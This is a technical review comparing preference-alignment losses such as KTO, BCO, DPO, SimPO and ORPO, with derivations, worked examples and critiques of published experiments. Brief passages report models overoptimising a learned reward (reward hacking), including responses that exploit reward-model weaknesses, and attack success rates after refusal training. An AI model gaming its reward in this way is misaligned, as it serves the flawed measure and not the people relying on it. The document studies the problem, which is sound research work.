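KTO takes its form from prospect theory, which describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, measure a response's gain as its implicit reward r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) minus a reference point z. With equal weight on good and bad examples, the loss is

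L_KTO = E₊[1 − σ(r − z)] + E₋[1 − σ(z − r)], where z = β KL(π‖π_ref).

The reference point z is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. Sampling these responses during training would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. They set negative estimates to zero and treat z as a constant when computing gradients.

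BCO is ordinary logistic regression on the labels, with the implicit reward as the score. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use

L_BCO = −E₊[log σ(r − δ)] − E₋[log σ(δ − r)].

The justification for BCO's loss is a proof that it is always greater than DPO's on the same pairs, so reducing it also limits DPO's loss. BCO subtracts a constant δ from both rewards, which doesn't change DPO's loss. The gap between the two losses on a pair is smallest when δ is midway between the winner's reward and the loser's. BCO sets δ midway between the average rewards of good and bad examples.

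In the complete BCO loss, Jung and colleagues also give more weight to bad examples whose prompts resemble those of the good ones. This corrects for differences between the prompts in the two groups. If a model writes well but codes badly, for example, most of its good examples will be answers to writing prompts and most of its bad ones will be answers to coding prompts. Haldar and colleagues leave out this weighting.

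Substituting T = σ(r − z) − ½ turns KTO's loss into 1 − (E₊[T] − E₋[T]), where E₊ and E₋ are expectations over good and bad responses. The minimum of this loss over all scoring functions is 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of good and bad responses. With T = σ(r − δ), the minimum of BCO's loss over all scoring functions is log 4 − 2 JS, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the same two distributions.

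Suppose the three responses A, B and C have these probabilities among good and bad examples.

| Response | p₊ | p₋ | R | Best σ(r − z) for KTO | Best σ(r − δ) for BCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.67 | 1 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

Total variation is ½(0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.4, so the minimal KTO loss is 0.6. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.091, so the minimal BCO loss is 1.386 − 0.182 = 1.204. KTO's best score depends only on whether a response is more common among good examples than among bad ones, so B and C get the same score. BCO's best score is the probability that a response is good when half of all examples are good, which differs between B and C.

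### A closed form for DPO

For DPO, Haldar and colleagues prove only that the minimal loss is at least −2m × TV, where m limits the size of the implicit reward. DPO's loss is always positive, so it exceeds this negative number for any data, which makes the bound uninformative. They add that the divergence DPO estimates has no closed form, and they leave open whether DPO's optimal policy favours responses with a high ratio R.

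Both questions have an answer if the winner and loser in each pair are independent draws from p₊ and p₋. Given two responses y and y′ in unknown order, Bayes's rule gives the probability that y is the good one as

p₊(y)p₋(y′)/(p₊(y)p₋(y′) + p₊(y′)p₋(y)) = σ(log R(y) − log R(y′)).

DPO therefore fits r = log R plus a constant, as BCO does. Its minimum loss is log 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs ordered (good, bad) and the same pairs in reverse order. In the example, that divergence is 0.167 and the loss is 0.526. BCO's loss is an upper bound on DPO's, but it is 1.204 at the same policy, so the bound is loose. The shared optimum explains better than this bound why BCO can replace DPO.

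Real preference pairs are usually not independent in this way. If Bradley–Terry raters compare responses drawn from π_ref in the running example, where the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, splitting the pairs into good and bad examples shrinks the fitted reward differences from 1 to about 0.9. At β = 1, the optimum is then (0.307, 0.380, 0.312) for BCO and (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) for DPO. Splitting the pairs loses some information, but not much in this case.

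### Can an implicit reward take the best values?

The theorem allows any scoring function, but an implicit reward comes from a policy whose probabilities add up to one. It must therefore satisfy Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) = 1. BCO's best score requires r = log R + δ, which meets this condition only if

δ = −β log Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) R(y)^(1/β).

The bad distribution in this example happens to equal the running example's reference policy, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Z is therefore 1 at β = 1, so no shift is needed and the optimal policy is p₊. At β = 0.5, Z is 1.8, so δ must be −0.294 and the optimal policy is (0.037, 0.463, 0.500).

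BCO's midpoint rule gives almost the right δ here and raises the minimal loss by less than 0.0001. A larger problem is that BCO uses one δ for the whole dataset, while Z varies between prompts. A prompt whose good and bad responses have the same distribution needs δ = 0 at any β, so at β = 0.5 no single δ suits both that prompt and the example. Haldar and colleagues divide by Z at the end of their proof to obtain a valid policy, but the division shifts the rewards by a different constant for each prompt. This can raise BCO's loss, though it would not affect DPO's.

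KTO's reference point imposes a stricter limit. Since z is the average of r over the policy's own responses, r − z averages zero over those responses and can't be large for all of them. In the example, the theorem requires σ(r − z) to be close to 1 for both B and C. The lowest KTO loss that any policy can reach is 0.80 at β = 0.1, 0.79 at β = 1 and 0.61 at β = 10. This minimum approaches the predicted 0.6 only as β grows, because small changes in probability then produce large rewards.

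This gap may be smaller for long responses, which have tiny probabilities under the reference policy. Suppose all the good responses together have a reference probability of e^(−100), and the trained policy gives them half its probability. At β = 0.1, their r − z is about 5 and their score is 0.993. KTO can come close to estimating total variation for rare responses, but the theorem's exact equality does not hold for the loss as people use it.

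### What the divergence reveals about the policy

The minimal loss depends only on p₊ and p₋, and measures how easy the good and bad examples are to tell apart. The policy depends on the scores that attain this minimum, so a lower minimum on one dataset than on another does not imply a better policy.

Haldar and colleagues call a method "alignment consistent" if its optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) h(R(y)) for some non-constant, non-decreasing function h. For BCO, h(R) = R^(1/β), so the optimal policy, when reachable, is the RLHF target policy for the reward log R. If the good and bad examples come from labelling one pool of responses, log R is the log-odds of approval plus a constant. This gives BCO's result a simple interpretation that does not depend on the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

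They also introduced a loss based on KL divergence, called KLDO:

L_KLDO = −E₊[r] + log E₋[e^r].

Its minimum is −KL(p₊‖p₋), or −0.365 in the example. Adding a constant to r leaves the loss unchanged, so for a single prompt a policy can always reach the minimum. Averaging over prompts inside the logarithm brings back the difficulty with Z. KLDO's optimal policy is also proportional to π_ref R^(1/β), so BCO and KLDO have the same target policy even though they estimate different divergences.

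For BCO and KLDO, Haldar and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy raises R to a large power as β tends to zero, which favours the response with the highest ratio. In the example, the policy would always answer C. This contradicts their claim that the optimal policy spreads its probability uniformly over the aligned responses in this limit.

### Safe and harmful prompts

Researchers had observed that aligned models represent safe and harmful prompts in separate clusters of hidden vectors. Haldar and colleagues attribute this separation to divergence estimation. They prove that a classifier built from an alignment-consistent policy always identifies harmful prompts correctly, but the classifier averages over responses that they select using the prompt's true label. The proof therefore doesn't show that the policy can detect harm by itself, and it doesn't involve hidden vectors.

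They built a compliance–refusal dataset for their experiments. For safe prompts, the good response was a real answer and the bad one was a fixed refusal. For harmful prompts, the good response was the refusal. After training, they measured the Bhattacharyya distance between the two clusters, which is larger when the clusters overlap less, and the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark that succeeded. Each cell gives the distance followed by the attack success rate.

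| Model | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.91, 6.2% | 3.71, 13.3% | 6.50, 4.7% | 5.75, 10.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.67, 21.2% | 4.06, 3.3% | 3.43, 0.0% | 4.42, 8.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.20, 5.0% | 1.76, 4.2% | 2.91, 1.7% | 10.13, 2.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.02, 87.7% | 5.01, 40.4% | 8.94, 3.1% | 5.98, 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.10, 4.6% | 4.25, 1.0% | 11.77, 0.6% | 9.19, 0.2% |

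BCO or KLDO had the lowest attack success rate on every model. Haldar and colleagues report a correlation of −0.44 between distance and the logarithm of attack success, with a p-value of 0.027. For the 20 trained models in the table, a correlation of that size would have a two-sided p-value of about 0.05, so the link is only suggestive. There are also clear exceptions, such as Llama 2, where BCO had the smallest distance of the four methods and the lowest attack success rate.

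Haldar and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker results to its divergence. They expect DPO to be less sensitive to large differences because, in a simulation with two bell curves, its divergence levelled off sooner than the others as the curves moved apart. But DPO, BCO and KLDO can have the same optimal policy, and in this dataset real answers and a fixed refusal hardly overlap. When there is no overlap, the KL divergence is infinite, KLDO's loss has no lower limit and DPO's margins can grow without limit. The methods probably differ in how quickly training moves the policy, which also depends on the learning rate and β.

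The choice of data mattered more consistently than the choice of loss. The bad response to a safe prompt was a refusal in the compliance–refusal data and a less preferred answer in the ordinary preference data. On Llama 3.2 1B, switching from ordinary preference data to compliance–refusal data reduced attack success from 8.8% to 6.2% for DPO and from 32.1% to 13.3% for KTO, and roughly halved it for BCO and KLDO.

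KLDO's answers to ordinary prompts were also competitive. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge, they beat DPO's for four of the five models. DPO won on Mistral, but the DPO-trained Mistral model had an attack success rate of 87.7%.

Other experiments do not support a general preference for BCO over KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced σ with log σ in KTO, which makes it similar to BCO apart from the reference point. With this change, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. One possible reason is label noise. If a good example has a reward 5 below the reference point, its gradient weight is 0.007 in KTO and 0.993 in BCO. The example therefore has almost no effect on training in KTO, which helps if the label is wrong but hurts if the label is correct and the example is difficult.

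In Jung and colleagues' experiments on paired data, adding the shift δ to plain logistic regression clearly improved results. On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, KTO improved on the supervised model by only about half as much as DPO did. On OpenAssistant conversations, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO did at least as well as DPO, even with one response per prompt (63.1% for KTO against 60.0% for DPO, each with a margin of about 3.7 points). The best loss seems to depend on the data and settings.

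### From labels to rewards and rankings

*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to numerical rewards, such as the score from an automatic check of a mathematical answer. Its method, f-GRPO, samples several responses from the current policy and treats those with above-average reward as good and those with below-average reward as bad. It gives more weight to responses with extreme rewards, then minimises a divergence-based loss.

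The two distributions never overlap, since a reward can't be both above and below average. The divergence between them is therefore at its maximum whatever the rewards are, so it can't measure progress. According to the theorem about the policy, each exact round keeps only the responses that scored above the previous policy's average, given suitable scoring functions and unlimited samples. In the running example, the first round removes A and the second removes B, whatever β is, as with PMPO's labels. Expected reward rises every round, but the policy eventually keeps only the responses with the highest reward.

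The paper reports that f-GRPO outperforms GRPO in mathematical reasoning. A hybrid, f-HAL, adds the divergence loss on stored preference data. Adding this loss restrains the policy when a learned reward is unreliable. In safety training, f-HAL reduced overoptimisation, which the paper calls reward hacking.

Ranked feedback needs a different way to define good and bad. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) counts a middle-ranked response as both. For a ranking of three, it weights the top response 2/3 and the middle one 1/3 in the good distribution, and the middle response 2/9 and the last 7/9 in the bad distribution.

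A better response provably never receives a lower implicit reward at the optimum, assuming that one hidden utility determines every ranking without error. The policy may still assign a higher probability to a worse response if the reference policy strongly favours that response and β is too large.

In tests with five-way rankings and models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the total variation and reverse KL versions beat existing ranking methods. The rankings came from a reward model, and the researchers kept only those with clear gaps between scores, so the data suited the theorem's assumption. No divergence has been best in every test. Total variation, for example, also underlies KTO, which did worse than BCO on every model in the safety tests.

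### PIPA: maximum likelihood with a constraint

Prior-informed preference alignment (PIPA; Li, Wang and Liu, 2025) also starts from good and bad labels but treats the policy as an estimate of p₊. Maximum likelihood for p₊ alone would use only the good examples, as supervised fine-tuning does. PIPA also uses the bad examples by adding an assumption that links the distributions of good and bad responses. Let g be the probability that a response to the prompt is good.

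The version called PIPA-N assumes that bad responses follow the reference policy. Bayes's rule then gives

P(good | y) = gπ(y)/(gπ(y) + (1 − g)π_ref(y)) = σ(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + log(g/(1 − g))).

Maximising the likelihood of the labels under this formula is the same as BCO with β = 1 and δ = log((1 − g)/g), except that PIPA learns g from the prompt with a small extra output layer. This gives each prompt its own shift, which BCO lacked, so an unrestricted PIPA-N policy can reach the minimum on every prompt.

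PIPA-M assumes instead that good and bad responses together follow the reference policy, so P(good | y) = gπ(y)/π_ref(y). Its optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) P(good | y), the same posterior that PMPO targets. If raters approve of responses A, B and C 25%, 62.5% and 75% of the time, and π_ref is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), PIPA-M gives (0.364, 0.455, 0.182) and PIPA-N gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). PIPA-N moves further from π_ref because it multiplies π_ref by the odds of approval rather than the probability.

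To recover DPO, Li and colleagues keep PIPA-N's assumption and consider one good and one bad response in unknown order, with each order equally likely. The probability of the recorded order is

π(y_w)π_ref(y_l)/(π(y_w)π_ref(y_l) + π(y_l)π_ref(y_w)) = σ(ρ),

which gives DPO's loss at β = 1. At other values of β, the policy is no longer an estimate of p₊. With p₊ and p₋ from the earlier example, DPO at β = 0.1 would answer C 99.2% of the time, although C makes up only 30% of the good responses.

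For unpaired data, setting log((1 − g)/g) equal to KL(π‖π_ref) gives P(good | y) = σ(r − z), again at β = 1. KTO maximises the average probability of the recorded labels under this formula, rather than the average log probability, so it is not maximum likelihood. Li and colleagues reasonably consider its assumption about g unnatural. At a divergence of 10 nats, it implies that only one response in 22,000 is good, regardless of how many are labelled good.

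PIPA was tested on mathematics problems with two 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Math and Qwen2.5-Math. In practice, PIPA applies its formulas to each token, and g depends on the text so far. The table gives accuracy after training on paired data with one label per answer.

| Method | GSM8K, DeepSeek | GSM8K, Qwen | MATH, DeepSeek | MATH, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.4% | 67.2% | 46.9% | 47.8% |
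| IPO | 69.1% | 72.3% | 46.9% | 50.0% |
| KTO | 76.7% | 62.5% | 47.4% | 46.5% |
| PIPA-M | 79.1% | 73.8% | 50.8% | 51.6% |
| PIPA-N | 80.3% | 70.9% | 52.3% | 47.3% |

PIPA-M did better than all three existing methods in every column, while PIPA-N did worse than IPO on Qwen. With unpaired data, both versions beat KTO in every comparison, by 3 to 10 points. Fixing g at 0.5 in PIPA-M reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 78.2% to 73.5% and on MATH from 51.8% to 47.9%, which is good evidence that learning g helps.

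The comparison with DPO and KTO is less clear because Li and colleagues ran both at β = 0.1, while PIPA corresponds to β = 1. They also used the supervised model as the reference in every method, although it was trained on correct answers and is therefore an odd stand-in for the distribution of bad answers. When they trained references that better matched PIPA's assumptions, using wrong answers for PIPA-N or all answers for PIPA-M, accuracy fell slightly. They suggest that a few passes through the data were not enough to learn these distributions. Still, PIPA's gains do not seem to require its assumptions about the reference to be accurate.

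## Losses without a reference model, and controlled comparisons

Almost every loss discussed so far compares the policy with a reference policy, which serves as the prior. SimPO and ORPO, two popular methods from 2024, leave out the reference policy, so it is less clear that they perform any kind of inference. Experiments that change one part of a loss at a time show how much each part matters in practice.

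### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, score a response by its average log-probability per token. If |y| is the number of tokens in y, the loss for simple preference optimisation (SimPO) is

L(π) = −E[log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ)].

The constant γ is a target margin by which the winner's score should exceed the loser's. Values of β between 2 and 2.5 and of γ between 0.5 and 1.5 generally worked well.

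Meng and colleagues wanted the training reward to match the quantity that guides generation, which they took to be a response's average log-probability. After DPO training, the rejected response still had the higher average log-probability in about half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly. Their argument applies better to beam search, which ranks candidate texts by average log-probability, than to ordinary sampling, which doesn't compare finished responses.

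### A uniform prior

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive part of this loss from an objective that replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, E[r(y)] + αH(π). As in Levine's account of control, this amounts to a uniform prior. The target policy is exp(r(y)/α)/Z, and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives

L(π) = −E[log σ(α log π(y_w) − α log π(y_l))].

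In the running example at α = 1, the target is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). It reproduces the raters' odds and ignores the starting model.

The algebra is correct for a finite set of responses, but a uniform distribution is a very poor prior for language. If responses can have up to 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, more than 99.999% of them have exactly 200 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish. At α = 1, a single good response would need a reward about 2,350 higher than gibberish to be as probable as all the gibberish together. Even with 10^100 equally good responses, the difference would have to be about 2,120. At a difference of only 10, raters already choose the better response 99.995% of the time.

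Çağatan and Akgün tested the length-normalised entropy bonus by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters online to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate where training with a KL penalty works well, all three models overoptimised whatever the size of the bonus. At a lower rate the smallest model improved, but it did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised with all six bonus sizes, even at the lowest learning rates. They suggest that a KL penalty pulls a drifting policy back, whereas an entropy bonus rewards the policy more as its responses become less probable. They ran each configuration only once, but overoptimisation is what we would expect if the policy's target were mostly gibberish.

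SimPO avoids the problem because its loss is never computed on gibberish and training starts from a fluent model. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates, but they found that the policy stayed fairly close to the starting model. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. The starting model therefore still influences the result, through the limited amount of training rather than the loss.

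### What length normalisation changes

Çağatan and Akgün say plainly that neither the length normalisation nor the margin follows from their derivation. Ignoring the margin for now, we can still ask which policy the normalised loss fits. Setting r(y) = (β/|y|) log π(y) + λ and solving for the policy gives

π(y) = exp(|y|(r(y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy maximises

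E[r(y)] + β E[(1 − log π(y))/|y|],

so SimPO without a margin does have a target policy and a regularised objective. The regulariser is an entropy bonus that counts for less in longer responses, plus a small bonus for brevity.

The Bayesian interpretation fails. The formula multiplies the constant λ by the length |y|, so λ cannot be factored out as 1/Z. Its contribution, exp(−λ|y|/β), resembles a prior over lengths, but λ depends on the rewards, so nobody could specify this prior before seeing them.

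Suppose only two responses are possible, with 10 and 20 tokens, and raters like them equally. Under a uniform prior over responses, the target gives each a probability of 0.5. SimPO instead gives them equal average log-probability per token, so the shorter response has a probability of 0.618 and the longer one 0.382. This difference comes from SimPO's length normalisation, since the raters had no preference. It may still be reasonable, because any particular long text is usually less probable than a short one.

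Length also changes the strength of regularisation. For two responses of 200 tokens, β = 2 has the same effect as β = 0.01 without length normalisation. For two responses of 20 tokens, the equivalent is β = 0.1.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, describe SimPO's implied reference policy as one whose log-probability is proportional to length, which they say is not a valid probability distribution. That seems too strict, because a model that picks every token uniformly from V options, including the end marker, gives a response the probability V^(−|y|), and these probabilities add up to one. When the log-ratio is divided by length, this reference contributes only the constant log V, which cancels between winner and loser. A valid reference therefore exists, but the KL objective gives no reason to divide the log-ratio by length.

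### The margin

The margin γ is harder to interpret as part of a likelihood. If two responses have equal scores and γ = 1, the formula gives each a 26.9% chance of beating the other, which leaves 46.2% unexplained. That remainder could be the probability of a tie, but the datasets record no ties. Meng and colleagues compare γ to home advantage in models of sports results. But the home team is known before the match, whereas SimPO assigns the advantage after the comparison, always to the response that lost.

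A margin also exaggerates the raters' preferences. If they choose one response 73.1% of the time, the best-fitting difference in score is 1 with no margin and 1.65 with γ = 1, as though they had chosen it 84% of the time. If the raters are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, as DPO's does.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, suggest treating the margin as a reference policy. They imagine a policy for which the winner's average token probability (a geometric mean) is always the same multiple of the loser's. Using this policy as the reference in length-normalised DPO gives SimPO's loss if the multiple is e^(γ/β). (Their formula omits the division by β.)

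Such a policy cannot be a prior in the usual sense, because it depends on the labels. For some datasets, no such policy exists. For example, if response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 1 beats 3, the multiple between 1 and 3 would have to equal both e^(γ/β) and its square.

Çağatan and Akgün make a related suggestion, that DPO's reference model mainly supplies a margin within a narrow range. They plotted log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) while training Pythia 1B and found little variation. But they plotted batch averages, which hide differences between pairs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 46.7 nats across individual pairs. Averages over 64 such pairs would have a standard deviation of only about 6 nats.

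### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, wanted to combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. When they fine-tuned a small model on only the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset, the rejected responses became more probable too. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) therefore adds a contrast to the usual likelihood loss:

L(π) = E[L_SFT(y_w) − λ log σ(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l))].

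Here L_SFT is the negative log-likelihood of the winner, and λ now weights the contrast. The odds of a response are odds(y) = P(y)/(1 − P(y)), where P(y) is the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

Hong and colleagues interpret odds of k as meaning that the model is k times as likely to produce the response as not. This would be true if P were the response's probability, but P is averaged over tokens. For a ten-token response with P = 0.5, the odds are 1, but the model produces the response about once in a thousand attempts. The averaging is also the only reason that using odds makes a difference. With actual response probabilities, 1 − P would be almost exactly one, so the odds ratio would be practically the same as a ratio of probabilities.

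Zhao and colleagues show that when the winner and loser have similar P, the contrast is close to a reference-free, length-normalised DPO loss with β = 1/(1 − P(y_l)). At P(y_l) = 0.5, β is 2, a typical value for SimPO.

ORPO's two terms have different targets. The likelihood term fits the distribution of winners, which reflects both the raters' choices and how often each response appears in the data. The contrast term fits a policy in which log odds(y) equals the reward plus a constant. If the responses in the running example are single tokens and the pairs come from π_ref, with identical pairs removed, the likelihood term's target is (0.206, 0.517, 0.277) and the contrast term's is (0.142, 0.309, 0.549).

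At λ = 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral, the combined optimum is (0.205, 0.502, 0.294), close to the first target. ORPO is therefore mostly maximum likelihood on the winners, with the dataset's distribution of responses as the prior. The full loss is a compromise that depends on λ and on how pairs are sampled, and it does not fit a single target policy defined in advance.

On AlpacaEval 2, without adjustment for length, Mistral 7B trained with ORPO had a win rate of 12.2%, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr β, a DPO-trained version of the same model. Each score has a standard error of about one point, and the training data differed, so this is hardly evidence that ORPO is better.

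### SimPO's lead over DPO

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other offline methods and tuned each one. All training used prompts from UltraFeedback. For the instruction-tuned models, the researchers generated new responses before training and ranked them with a reward model. The table shows some of the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | ORPO | SimPO | SimPO, γ = 0 | SimPO, no length normalisation |
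|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, supervised | 15.1% | 14.7% | 21.5% | 16.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 24.5% | 32.1% | 30.9% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | 18.2% | 12.2% | 22.0% | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 28.5% | 44.7% | – | – |

Without length normalisation, SimPO produced long, repetitive text and did worse than DPO. The margin γ helped much less when the starting model was already instruction-tuned. Increasing γ always improved accuracy on held-out pairs, but the win rate eventually fell, so accuracy was again a poor guide to quality.

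SimPO's lead over DPO was consistent on AlpacaEval 2, but it shrank to 1.2 points on Arena-Hard for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the methods scored almost the same on MT-Bench. GPT-4 models judged all three benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, a Gemma 2 model rose from 36th to 25th place after training with SimPO. This shows that SimPO improved the model, but not that it did so more than DPO would have.

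SimPO also reduced training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with an ordinary implementation of DPO. Computing the reference model's log-probabilities separately can remove the memory difference.

### RainbowPO: one component at a time

Zhao and colleagues split more than ten offline methods into seven components, then added each component to DPO separately. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three epochs on its own responses, ranked by a reward model. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B Instruct judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.

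In the experiments, a mixed reference is a weighted combination of the original reference and SimPO's margin. Contextual scaling changes β for each pair according to the reference model's uncertainty. Rejection sampling changes how developers select responses for the dataset. The table gives changes in length-adjusted win rate in percentage points.

| Component | Added to DPO: GPT-4 | Added to DPO: Llama | Added to length-normalised DPO: GPT-4 | Added to length-normalised DPO: Llama |
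|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +2.39 | +3.59 | – | – |
| Mixed reference | −1.70 | +2.89 | +3.18 | +0.54 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.74 | +2.28 | +1.65 | +0.51 |
| Margin | −0.18 | +1.23 | −1.50 | −0.38 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.99 | +1.08 | −1.05 | −0.34 |
| IPO's squared loss | −2.35 | +0.35 | – | – |
| Likelihood of the winner | – | – | −4.37 | −0.95 |

The GPT-4 scores have standard errors of about 0.8, so the difference between two models has a standard error of roughly 1.1. Length normalisation is the only addition to plain DPO that clearly helps under both judges. This gain depends on the adjustment for length, because under GPT-4 the unadjusted win rate rose by only 0.08 points while the responses became shorter. Four of the other five changes improve on plain DPO under one judge but do worse under the other.

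The components also interact. Rejection sampling helped DPO slightly but did not help after length normalisation. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred response, which kept refusals from collapsing in Razin and colleagues' experiment, reduced quality here.

The combined method, RainbowPO, uses length normalisation, a mixed reference and contextual scaling. It scored 51.7% with GPT-4 as the judge. Removing the mixed reference lowered this to 50.5% but raised the score from the Llama judge from 63.9% to 64.6%, so whether that component helps depends on the judge. Part of the improvement, 1.1 points, came from adjusting the learning-rate warm-up, which is separate from the loss. The researchers tuned each new component with the earlier ones held fixed, so RainbowPO received more tuning than the methods it built on.

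Training length had a large effect on the comparison between DPO and SimPO. The last column gives win rates without adjustment for length.

| Method | Epochs | GPT-4, adjusted | Llama, adjusted | GPT-4, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 38.0% | 55.5% | 37.4% |
| SimPO | 1 | 48.0% | 61.9% | 41.2% |
| DPO, further tuned | 3 | 43.7% | 60.1% | 43.9% |
| SimPO, further tuned | 3 | 48.4% | 60.9% | 44.6% |

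After one epoch, SimPO led by 10 points with GPT-4 as the judge. With more training and tuning, the lead fell to 4.7 points, and it was only 0.8 points with the Llama judge. The unadjusted win rates were almost level, and most of SimPO's remaining advantage came from its responses being about a fifth shorter. ORPO scored 22.9% after one epoch, no better than the untrained model.

### Reward-aware preference optimisation

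Sun and colleagues, at NVIDIA, use the size of the reward difference as well as its sign. With u for π/π_ref, their loss is

D[β(log u_1 − log u_2) ‖ η(r(y_1) − r(y_2))],

where D is a measure of distance and η scales the rewards. If D is the squared difference, this is the distillation loss of Fisch and colleagues, and fixing the reward difference for every pair gives IPO. Alternatively, D can compare the preference probabilities that the two differences imply, using the KL divergence from the reward's probability to the policy's. DPO is then the case in which the reward difference is infinite.

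The framework also covers some online training. With several fresh responses per prompt, the squared version has the same gradient as REINFORCE leave-one-out, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. These connections are derived mathematically, but SimPO fits less well because it requires γ = 0 and the unusual reference policy described above.

Sun and colleagues treated the reward model Nemotron-4-340B-RM as the true judge, using it both to label supervised Llama 3 models' responses to 120,000 prompts and later to score the trained models. The table gives win rates against the supervised model on held-out prompts. The 8B results are averages of three runs with 95% confidence intervals, and each 70B result comes from one run.

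| Training | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 ± 1.2% | 81.7% |
| SimPO | 71.6 ± 1.1% | 79.6% |
| KL version, offline | 69.1 ± 1.5% | 78.7% |
| KTO | 65.8 ± 3.0% | 68.9% |
| Squared version, offline | 63.3 ± 1.3% | 72.1% |
| KL version, online, true judge | 78.6 ± 0.1% | 85.7% |
| KL version, online, learned reward model | 57.3 ± 1.6% | 52.9% |

DPO, SimPO and the KL version performed about equally well at 8B, much as GPO's losses had similar trade-offs on summaries. At 70B, DPO was slightly ahead. KTO and the squared version were worse at both sizes. Using four responses per prompt instead of two made no significant difference offline.

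Access to the judge mattered much more. The online 8B model scored 21 points lower, and well below offline DPO, when a reward model learned from the preference data replaced the judge. Fresh samples therefore helped only when the reward was reliable.

The design removes any mismatch between the labels and the evaluation, so it measures how well each method optimises a given judge rather than how good the responses are. Responses that exploit a weakness in the reward model are rated as better in both the labels and the evaluation. The design also does not adjust for length, which may be one reason SimPO's advantage on AlpacaEval 2 did not reappear. MT-Bench was too noisy to detect even the steady improvement in the judge's scores during training.

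### A unification along three axes

In their January 2026 survey, Raheja and Pochhi organise preference learning by preference model, regularisation and data distribution. They say that DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO are all special cases of one objective, which in the notation used here is E[ℓ(βρ)]. Their theorem covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC, which GPO had already unified. (They attribute the objective to Azar and colleagues, whose function Ψ acts on preference probabilities instead of margins.)

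The survey describes the other methods and classifies them in a table, but it does not derive them from the objective. SimPO and ORPO cannot be special cases of this objective, because ρ contains the reference policy and their losses do not.

Raheja and Pochhi also claim that the axes predict how methods fail, but their predictions are inconsistent. They first attribute mode collapse to an overly strong KL penalty and later to weak regularisation. They describe SimPO's margin as explicit regularisation, although it increases the score difference that the loss fits. Their data axis has more theory behind it, taken mainly from Song and colleagues' work on coverage. But they state that online methods need coverage only of the optimal policy, whereas Song and colleagues' theorem assumes coverage of every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference.

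The survey recommends SimPO as the default for most developers. Its results table gives length-adjusted win rates for Llama 3 8B of 25.1% with DPO and 31.5% with SimPO, which don't match Meng and colleagues' results for either of their Llama 3 settings. The controlled comparisons support a weaker recommendation, that SimPO is worth trying when long answers are a problem.

Raheja and Pochhi's advice about data is better supported. They cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which better preference data improved performance by 8%, while replacing DPO with PPO improved it by 2.5%. Sun and colleagues' results are consistent with this advice, since the quality of the reward model made a far larger difference than the choice between DPO and SimPO.
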